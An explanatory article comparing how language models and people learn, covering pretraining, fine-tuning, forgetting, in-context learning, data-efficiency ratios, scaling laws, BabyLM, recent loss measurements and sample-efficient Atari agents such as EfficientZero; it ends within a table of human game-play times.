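# Sample efficiency, continual learning and retention in AI systems and people

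## How language models learn and what is compared with people

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience without losing what came before. Retention is how much earlier learning a learner can still use after time has passed or after it has learned other things. Researchers apply these terms to people, animals and artificial neural networks, and much of the current debate concerns large language models, the networks inside products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People pick up new skills from a handful of examples and keep many of them for years. Language models now do expert work in many fields, but to reach that level they take in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and their developers normally stop changing them at release.

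In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asked when an AI video editor would, after six months in the job, understand a channel and its audience as well as a human hire, and put even odds on 2032. Learning in an accounts department is easier to assess, because someone can write down the rules and check the answers. Suppose a company takes on a graduate and a language model in the same week and gives both six months to learn its accounting rules: which repairs count as investment, when a late-paying client calls for a reserve, and why one subsidiary books its rent differently from the rest.

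### Training before release

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, units that average a little less than a word. The network receives a run of tokens and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction would have made it more likely. In symbols, the weights $\theta$ move so as to reduce

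$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average surprise over the $T$ tokens of the text. Nobody tells the network what accounting is. But the words after "depreciation reduces the book value of" are easier to predict for a network whose weights encode something about ledgers, and so training leaves such knowledge behind. Every token counts equally in the average, a company's most important rule no more than the page number beneath it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, puts this stage at weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

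Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. In supervised fine-tuning, the new data are worked examples, and the arithmetic is the same as in pretraining. The examples might be several thousand past invoices, each with the correct booking as the text to predict.

Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and reward instead of worked answers. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout. A person, a second model or an automatic check scores it, and the algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. For the accounts department, the check might be whether a month's entries match the audited books. Patel points out in a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that this works only if the model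 already has some chance of producing a correct attempt, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

Developers also use distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of another model, or the outputs it produces itself under better conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. So few were enough because the student model had already been pretrained, and the 1,000 examples don't include the pretraining data.

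Pretraining sets all of a model's weights, but the later training stages differ in how many they change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage and counted the weights that had changed by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning left 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% unchanged. The researchers then repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same models, with test scores as good or better. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly uses text close to what the model would already write, so small adjustments are enough, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses other people's worked examples, which change the model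 more.

The percentages depend partly on rounding. Models store weights in a format whose smallest step grows with the size of the number, so a single fixed tolerance treats large and small weights unequally. Using a measure that allows for this, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, though fewer in recent models than the earlier figures suggested. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports the same ordering but finds most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues had found them spread evenly across layers. These counts don't measure forgetting, but they lend some support to the idea that reinforcement learning disturbs old abilities less because it changes less of the network.

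### Why the weights stop changing

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release, so praise or correction that a user types into a chat doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, gives several reasons for this. Malicious users could teach a self-updating model to be racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would weaken the effects of its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that the results of safety tests done before release might no longer hold for a model that has changed since. Updating also creates a commercial risk, because one set of weights usually serves many customers, and a model that learned from one company's chats could reveal confidential information, such as its finance department's reserve policy, to a competitor.

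Continual learning involves a trade-off between stability, a network's hold on what it has learned, and plasticity, its remaining ability to learn new things. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version of the problem, in which tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data. The learner must master the newest task while keeping its total error over all tasks so far low, although it can no longer freely consult the old data. This is difficult because the same weights serve both stability and plasticity. If developers train the model on a new lease rule in April, they may change weights that January's rule about repairs depended on. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Freezing all the weights gives complete stability but no plasticity. Less extreme methods penalise changes to weights that mattered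 for earlier tasks, give each task its own part of the network, or use replay, which mixes old examples, stored or self-generated, into training on new ones.

Developers do release revised versions of their models. Transformer overstates how much training an update requires when it describes the process as retraining on all the old material plus the new. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned new bodies of text and performed almost as well as before on the old ones. The training included a little of the old text and used a suitable schedule for the size of the weight changes. Released models ordinarily do not undergo this kind of training while in use.

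### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can improve at a task within a session without any change to its weights. It does this by using its context, which is the text it has as input while it answers, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. This is called in-context learning.

GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known. Until then, researchers typically fine-tuned a language model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples to get it to do a new task well. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 examples into GPT-3's context, which held 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a quiz test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure beat the best fine-tuned systems that, like GPT-3, could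 not look anything up. In a test with invented words, the researchers defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who "started doing these crazy farduddles". Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples.

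A network can learn from examples in its context without changing its weights because the intermediate numbers it computes depend on the whole context. A component called attention lets the calculation for each new token draw on earlier tokens, so twenty correctly booked invoices change how the network processes the twenty-first. Pretraining builds this ability because ordinary text is full of patterns that start and then repeat, and a network that detects a pattern early predicts the rest better. How to interpret the computation is still an open question. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several candidates, including Bayesian inference and an internal version of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training.

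Brown and colleagues also left open how much GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt and how much it recognises one it met in training. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, while the use of a nonsense word is more likely to be learned from the examples. They added that it is also unclear what people learn from scratch. For example, the graduate who masters accruals in the first week may only be remembering a lecture.

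With the manual and a few dozen booked invoices in its context, the model in the accounts department may do competent work within minutes on Monday. That context is lost when the session closes, so on Tuesday the work starts again from the released model. Patel described the same problem in co-writing essays with a model, whose suggestions became good after a few corrected paragraphs but whose grasp of Patel's style was lost when the session ended. Developers lengthen sessions by compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary, and many products keep notes in a separate store. Summaries lose information, and Patel saw a coding tool reverse a hard-won optimisation because the summary no longer included the reason for it. Patel compared this approach to teaching the saxophone by giving each new pupil written notes on the last one's mistakes. Patel expected summaries to be most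 brittle outside software, which is mostly text, though accounting rules are closer to software than to the saxophone in this respect.

### Four questions about the same six months

A manager reviewing the two newcomers in June would have four separate questions, but people often treat these as one question when they argue about AI and human learning.

People and models can be compared by how much data they need to learn a skill. The graduate may have needed thirty invoices and a few corrections to grasp the rule on repairs. The model may need no more than that if the manual is in its context, but it may need thousands of examples if its developers have to teach it the rule by fine-tuning its weights.

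A graduate keeps learning on the job, but a frozen model does not. The graduate learns from mistakes made in April and does better work in May, without anyone arranging it. A frozen model that starts with an empty context is as likely to make the same mistakes in June as it was in January.

People forget gradually, starting with the rules they seldom use. A language model's frozen weights do not decay, so whatever training put there is as available after a year as on the first day. The model instead loses information abruptly, when a session ends or when further training overwrites something it learned earlier.

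Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those met in training. If the company buys a foreign firm whose leases are unlike any in the manual, a graduate who understood why the lease rule exists may cope, while one who memorised thirty bookings may not. Models can fail in the same way. Brown and colleagues warned that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, in which case a human-level test score exaggerates the model's real ability.

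Scores alone may not show whether anything was learned. Say the graduate goes from 55% correct bookings in January to 85% in June, while the model goes from 90% to 91%. The model is more accurate in both months but has learned almost nothing. Learning gain is a system's performance with earlier experience minus its performance without it. The manager can measure the model's gain directly by also giving June's invoices to a fresh copy. The graduate can't be copied, so the manager has to use the January score as the baseline, and some of the apparent gain may only reflect easier invoices in June.

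### Where the count begins

A prior is what a learner already assumes or knows before it meets a new task, and priors are the main difficulty in comparing people with models. A graduate starting a job has a brain shaped by evolution, some twenty years of life and perhaps an accounting degree. A model starts either with random weights or already trained on much of the written record. If counting begins on the first day at work, the trained model may need fewer examples than the graduate. If it begins at birth for the graduate and at random weights for the model, the model has used vastly more text. Both counts are legitimate, but the first measures the data needed to learn an additional skill and the second measures the data needed to build the whole ability. A ratio that takes its human figure from the first count and its machine figure from the second means very little.

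A 2026 LessWrong post, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, argues that the most startling published ratios leave out what people learned beforehand: a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has had nearly two decades of preparation. Its main evidence is a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed the cues that players normally rely on from a platform video game. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, hid which surfaces would bear weight, and turned the screen on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. When they masked the main object cues together, completion time rose from under two minutes to over twenty, and players explored almost at random. The researchers also tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller related game. Losing most of these cues hardly affected it, because it had never used them. Much of the human advantage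 in a new game is therefore prior knowledge. The experiment cannot show how much of the rest comes from a better way of learning, since even the most confused players still knew that objects persist and that actions have effects.

In a reply under the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that comparing a person's driving lessons with a company's fleet data is unfair. He proposed a fairer test in which a general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience from virtual worlds, videos and books, and then thirty hours at the wheel. Byrnes argued that no existing algorithm would pass, even with that experience. The post's author conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are missing but attributed much of the shortfall to the small size of networks that fit in a car.

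Evolution's contribution to human learning is harder to count. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that evolution did not serve as humanity's pretraining because the genome stores too little. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. This is a good argument against inherited weights but a weaker one against inherited priors, because a short specification can still build a strong bias into a learner, and Patel thinks evolution may have found the settings and goals of the learning process. His other point does not depend on the role of evolution. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, yet developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce training material for a single new skill in a model that has already finished pretraining. Even after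 pretraining, then, a model often needs a few dozen examples to learn a new skill in its context, and far more if developers train the skill into its weights so that it lasts.

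## Learning language from millions or trillions of words

The difference in data is largest when we count from birth for the person and from random weights for the model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. That is consistent with sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years, which make about 105,000 hours and 210 million words. Patel puts the training data of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had 100,000 times as many as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has had a million times as many.

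Recordings of children suggest a somewhat lower human figure. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) recorded whole days in the lives of young children. From their data, the organisers of BabyLM, a competition in training models on child-sized amounts of text, estimated that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, compared with almost 12 million at Patel's rate. The BabyLM estimate comes to 36 to 126 million words by age eighteen. The recordings leave out what older children read, which may explain much of the difference. A lower human count would widen the gap between people and models. The amount of text used to train frontier models is less certain, since developers seldom publish it.

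The ratio of total intake alone doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the two learners end up with different skills. The graduate in the accounts department got one or two languages and an ordinary education from 200 million tokens, while the model got dozens of languages, most programming languages and a working knowledge of medicine, law and chemistry from its trillions. Nobody knows how much text today's methods would need to produce a model with only the graduate's knowledge, but it is presumably less than a frontier model gets.

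### What the senses add

Children also see, hear, touch and move. A child who hears the word "zebra" at the zoo can already tell animals from fences and horses from dogs, so they only have to connect the new word to something familiar. A network trained on text alone must learn what a zebra is from the words that appear around it. Patel estimates that counting sensory experience would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the ratio to somewhere between 100 and 10,000.

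Sensory input can be converted to tokens only very roughly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while people make choices and act at about 10 bits a second. Over the waking hours of eighteen years, the raw sensory input comes to nearly 400 million billion bits, a hundred times more than 100 trillion tokens of text stored in the ordinary way. Most of that input is repetition, such as the sight of the same kitchen wall from one moment to the next. At 10 bits a second, the total would be far smaller than the text.

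Patel answers the sensory objection without using the conversion. Vision supplies most of people's sensory input, yet people born blind aren't far behind everyone else in intelligence, as they should be if sheer volume of sensation made people intelligent. Deaf people who sign and read take in even less language than Patel's 200 million tokens, but they have the same general intelligence as hearing people. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at nineteen months and still earned a university degree.

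This is strong evidence against volume as the explanation. It is weaker evidence that sensory experience doesn't matter, because deafblind people still have touch, smell and movement, and they can act. A child who reaches for a cup finds out at once whether it was where it seemed to be, whereas a network in pretraining can't act and observe the result. The cases of blindness and deafness don't rule out that a modest amount of experience from acting could teach more than its size suggests. A fair count would also have to include the images in frontier models' training data, which would raise the ratio again.

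### What larger models could save

Another possible explanation is that the brain is larger than the models. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion weights. Larger networks need less text to reach the same loss, so perhaps a network as large as the brain would learn as efficiently as people do.

A formula for how loss depends on size and data allows a rough test of this idea. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text. The paper is usually known as the Chinchilla paper, after a model its researchers built. They fitted the results with

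$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because some of any text is unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for a finite network, and the last is the penalty for finite data.

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the network must therefore halve the data. The best split is the one at which a small percentage increase in $N$ lowers the loss by exactly as much as the matching decrease in $D$ raises it. Differentiating the formula gives

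$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{A}{N^{a}} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Now let the network grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to fill the space it leaves without changing the loss. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

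With the original exponents, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, an infinitely large network needs about 8.5 times less data. The research group Epoch AI later refitted the same results and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. Patel rounds the limit to 10. A network with 20 times as many weights, roughly the brain's number of synapses by Patel's figures, would need only 4.5 times less data with the original exponents. Size alone therefore cannot explain a 100,000-fold gap.

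The calculation assumes the developer started from the best split. Many developers deliberately train a small network on far more text than that, because small networks are cheaper to run. The size penalty is then a larger part of the loss, so removing it saves more. At a hundred times the optimal number of tokens per weight, the same formula gives a saving of about 200-fold. With 100 trillion tokens, Patel's guess of 5 trillion weights gives 20 tokens per weight, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. If the guess is right, the smaller saving calculated for the best split applies to frontier models.

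A more basic limitation is that the formula describes only one training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues used one family of networks and one training procedure, and trained them on each piece of text only once. A different recipe would have different constants. The calculation supports Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve from current models, but it can't show how far a better recipe would move the models' curve.

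### Better recipes for scarce text

Developers have had little reason to look for training methods that need less text, because more text was usually available. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for such methods because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. They set no limit on computing but fixed the text at 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a childhood.

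Kim and colleagues' baseline followed the existing practice for scarce text, which is to train on it repeatedly and use a larger network. Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text help almost as much as fresh text. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, too many passes caused overfitting, meaning that the network memorised the training text and became worse at predicting new text. Larger networks also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

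To prevent this, the researchers increased weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that the network retains only what the text keeps reinforcing. For their largest networks, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, performance improved with each increase in network size they tried. They also trained ensembles, sets of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their text, and averaged the networks' predictions. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million weights each had a lower loss than the researchers had extrapolated for a single network of unlimited size. They attribute this to each network learning only some of the useful patterns in the text, and a different selection each time.

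The table gives each saving as the multiple of the text that the baseline would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Best networks trained | Extrapolated to unlimited size and number |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one network | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The best ensemble had five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, or 35 weights in total for every token of text. The finished model can be smaller, because when the researchers distilled an ensemble of eight networks into one network the size of a single member, it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

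They reported a much larger saving, 17.5-fold, when they gave extra mathematics training to a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for a standard run on 73 billion. But the standard run had poorly chosen settings. Smaller training batches and repeated passes over the text, without an ensemble, accounted for about half of the improvement on 4 billion tokens.

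Fivefold is the more relevant figure for learning from scratch and would reduce a gap of 100,000 to about 20,000. It already includes the extrapolation to unlimited network size, so it can't be multiplied by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula. The researchers' fitted curves predict that the saving persists with more text, but their experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of even 20 trillion.

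Other recipes use computing to make new training data. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, paired similar documents from a fixed collection, trained a model to write one of each pair from the other, and added its output to the training text. In runs of up to a trillion tokens, this recovered up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more original text would have brought. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained a network to predict grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules. The network then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and about 160 million tokens of these grids prepared it better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Some of what a network usually learns from huge amounts of text therefore seems to be a general ability to find rules, which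 it can also learn from other data.

### What models learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM competition is the most direct attempt to compare people and models at the same skill with similar amounts of language. Since 2023, its organisers have asked entrants to train the best model they can with a budget of 10 million or 100 million words. The standard rules limit the number of words and passes over the text but not the amount of computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

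Its best-known test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the top English score on the fourth edition's multilingual leaderboard, as of 6 May 2026, was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. The best Dutch and Chinese models, each trained on 50 million words, scored 81.70% and 78.60% on tests in their own languages. When Warstadt and colleagues introduced BLiMP in 2020, the pooled judgement of human readers matched the intended answer on 96.4% of pairs.

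Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared the winners of the first three editions with similar models and found them generally below human level on grammar. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects, as did sorting it from simple to complex. Adjusting the training to the model's own progress has worked better. The 2025 winner among models trained on 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and its training hid words less often once they had become easy to guess.

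These models also have more help than the word limit suggests. The rules now allow up to ten passes over 100 million words, or a billion words of reading, which is about five times Patel's estimate for a whole childhood. The first two editions had no cap on passes. Their organisers argued that people also return to their memories of what they have heard, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. A third of the 2024 winner's text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model, and the word count excludes what that model had read. Only about 10% of the winner's text was speech directed at children.

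Even with these qualifications, the results show that a model can learn most of the grammatical contrasts in BLiMP from about as many words as a teenager has heard. Basic grammar therefore explains little of the ratio of 100,000. Much of the remaining text that a frontier model uses probably goes toward learning facts, rare subjects and skills that few people have. Models still fall short of human readers after ten times the exposure, which suggests that children also learn grammar itself more efficiently.

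### The faster fall in loss in 2026

BabyLM models are tiny, and until recently outsiders could only guess whether the largest models were learning more from their data. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes using loss as a shared measure for safety limits. The 13 models, dating from GPT-3.5 onward, were all tested on the same OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token, which pretraining reduces.

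*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The multiple depends on the fit, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

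The measurements have some weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post is sceptical of this, and a change of tokens in 2024 could hardly explain a bend in 2026. Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Techkoll reports that METR sees a speed-up there too, though less clearly, and warns against comparing the two companies' figures directly because they use different test data.

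Under the Chinchilla formula, steady growth in computing doesn't produce a curve that bends this way. If network size and data grow by a constant factor each year, each penalty shrinks by a constant percentage, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. Something must have changed, but a chart of loss against date can't show what. In the formula, ten times more text lowers the data penalty as much as a recipe that gets ten times more out of each token, but only the recipe would be a gain in sample efficiency. A training mix with more code could also lower the loss on OpenAI's code without any improvement in how the network learns.

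The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes as a default hypothesis, not an established one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. If so, the new models benefited from both better methods and more computing, in unknown proportions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. That timing fits the bend in the curve.

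Patel had argued in June that better and more plentiful data drove most recent progress, citing the fact that the best open models trail closed ones by only about four months. The short gap supports this argument because competitors can obtain training data by querying a public model but can't copy its developer's training tricks that way. This is indirect evidence at best, since tricks also spread when researchers publish or change jobs, and it predates OpenAI's figures.

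Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o had about the same pretraining loss as o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, but scored 127 on a capability index while o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The reverse may be happening in 2026, since OpenAI's loss has a bend that METR didn't find in two capability indexes.

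The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether OpenAI's newer models need less data for the same result. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka says he would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That plot would separate the effect of more compute from other changes, but a developer can use the same amount of compute on a larger network or on more text. Testing a claim about sample efficiency would also require the number of tokens used to train each model or, preferably, a comparison of models trained on the same text with an old and a new recipe.

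## How many attempts it takes to learn a game, a car or an office task

People also seem to need far less practice than machines when they learn by doing. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He argues that even counting 16 years of earlier physical experience, the teenager has used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours, or about 3,600 times the waking life of a sixteen-year-old, which fits Patel's range. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles autonomously, which is about 70 times that waking life and well below his range. Neither total measures how much driving the training needed, because the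 cars could already drive when they covered many of those miles. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

The numbers for StarCraft II, a strategy game, are more extreme. DeepMind's program AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes per game. Copies of it then played one another on many machines for 44 days. At the published training speed, that comes to about 13,300 years of game time. A person can become competitive in well under a year, but AlphaStar reached a higher standard: Grandmaster, the top league. A professional with 10,000 hours of practice is a fairer comparison, and AlphaStar's self-play still took nearly 12,000 times as many hours of game time.

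Patel's other example is robotics. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work alone. The operator, though, only has to learn how the controls move the arm. The robot's network also has to learn to see, reach and grasp, which the operator already knows how to do.

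### Two hours of Atari

Old video games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give people and programs the same amount of practice. The Atari 100k benchmark consists of 26 games and allows a program 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. The human players whose scores serve as the baseline also had two hours to get used to each game. The usual measure is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}},$$

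so random play scores 0% and the human baseline 100%. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, reached a median of 96% across the games, but it needed about 925 hours of play in each.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, which reached a median of 109.0% and a mean of 194.3% after two hours. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and tries out moves inside that model before it makes them in the real game. It works like this:

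1. A network compresses recent screen images into a list of numbers, the state.
2. Another network takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the reward. Two more outputs estimate how promising each action is and how many points will follow from a state.
3. The program searches. It follows a line of imagined actions from the current state, adds one new state at the end, and uses the estimated points there to revise its rating of every action along the line. It favours actions that look good or that it has seldom tried. It repeats this 50 times.
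4. It picks a real action according to how often the search tried each one, and stores what happens.
5. Training adjusts the networks so that their predictions move closer to the real rewards, the later results and the choices the search made.

The search usually finds better actions than the network's first guess. Training the network on those actions improves its next guess, which makes the next search better.

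DeepMind's earlier program MuZero worked this way too, but it averaged only 56% after two hours of play. It learned its world model from rewards and from its own estimates of value and good play, which give little to learn from when points are rare. EfficientZero also compares each predicted state with the state computed from the next real image, so it has hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. When Ye and colleagues removed this comparison, the mean fell from 194% to 88%.

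Two smaller changes each added nearly 50 points to the mean. First, EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few moves rather than the reward at each move. In Pong, for example, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to predict the exact frame in which the point will be lost. Second, EfficientZero uses fewer of the real rewards from older recordings, in which a weaker version of the program was playing, and estimates the rest with a new search.

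EfficientZero's results varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. It beat the human baseline in 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it scored about 14 times as much as the person, and that one game accounts for more than a quarter of its mean. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 97 points against the person's 69,571. The human baseline is also a beginner's score. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that human world records average 123,000% on the same scale, against about 11,000% for an Atari program called LBC.

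Later systems have improved on this modestly. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%, and its program beat the human baseline in 15 games. The program scored zero in Freeway and 100 points in Private Eye. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. *Simulus* (2025), another agent with a world model, beat the baseline in 13 games. EfficientZero trains separate networks for each game, whereas *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110.4% from a single model for all of them.

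BBF can learn from two hours of play without a world model. It had a mean score of 224.7% and a median of 91.7% in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their estimates. This raised the mean of the middle half of the scores from 84% to 96% of the human baseline, but used about eight times the computing. A single network of roughly the same total size scored 72%, lower than the original. Kim and colleagues had found a similar advantage for ensembles when text was scarce. Feigenbaum and colleagues also point out that the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, so the benchmark leaves out some of the games in which people would probably do best.

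### Whether imagined play counts

A program with a good world model can improve its play entirely in simulation. It then needs the real game only to build and correct the model, according to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026). EfficientZero, for example, trained for 120,000 rounds on batches of 256 stored positions and ran new searches for 99% of those positions. Even at one search per position, that comes to about 1.5 billion simulated steps, or 15,000 for every real one. Those steps would take more than three years at the speed of the real game.

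*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says that whether EfficientZero is more sample efficient than a person depends on how one measures it, because it simulates dozens of games for each real step. Patel's point holds even though the simulations are short look-aheads, not whole games. Steven Byrnes made a stronger version of it in his replies to the LessWrong post on the sample efficiency gap. Even if AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated its other tens of millions, Byrnes would still consider the tens of millions an important fact about how it learns. He added that a person who plays chess in their head is paying little attention to the outside world, so imagined practice replaces real experience rather than adding to it. He also found it implausible that people unconsciously run huge numbers of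 fast simulations.

Imagined steps add no information about the game beyond what the two hours of real play and the program's design supplied, so EfficientZero needs little data but a lot of rehearsal. For a company whose robots break when they fall, only the real attempts matter. But if Byrnes is right that people rehearse far less, EfficientZero's score doesn't show that it learns the way they do, even though they get a similar result from the same two hours.

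### What players bring to a new game

A person playing an unfamiliar game already expects keys to open doors and spikes to hurt. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave each version of their disguised platform game to 120 new players. Comparing how long players took on each version shows which expectations help most.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish, in minutes |
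|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen turned on its side | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects with misleading looks, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 |
| Same background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
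| All these object cues hidden at once | 20 |

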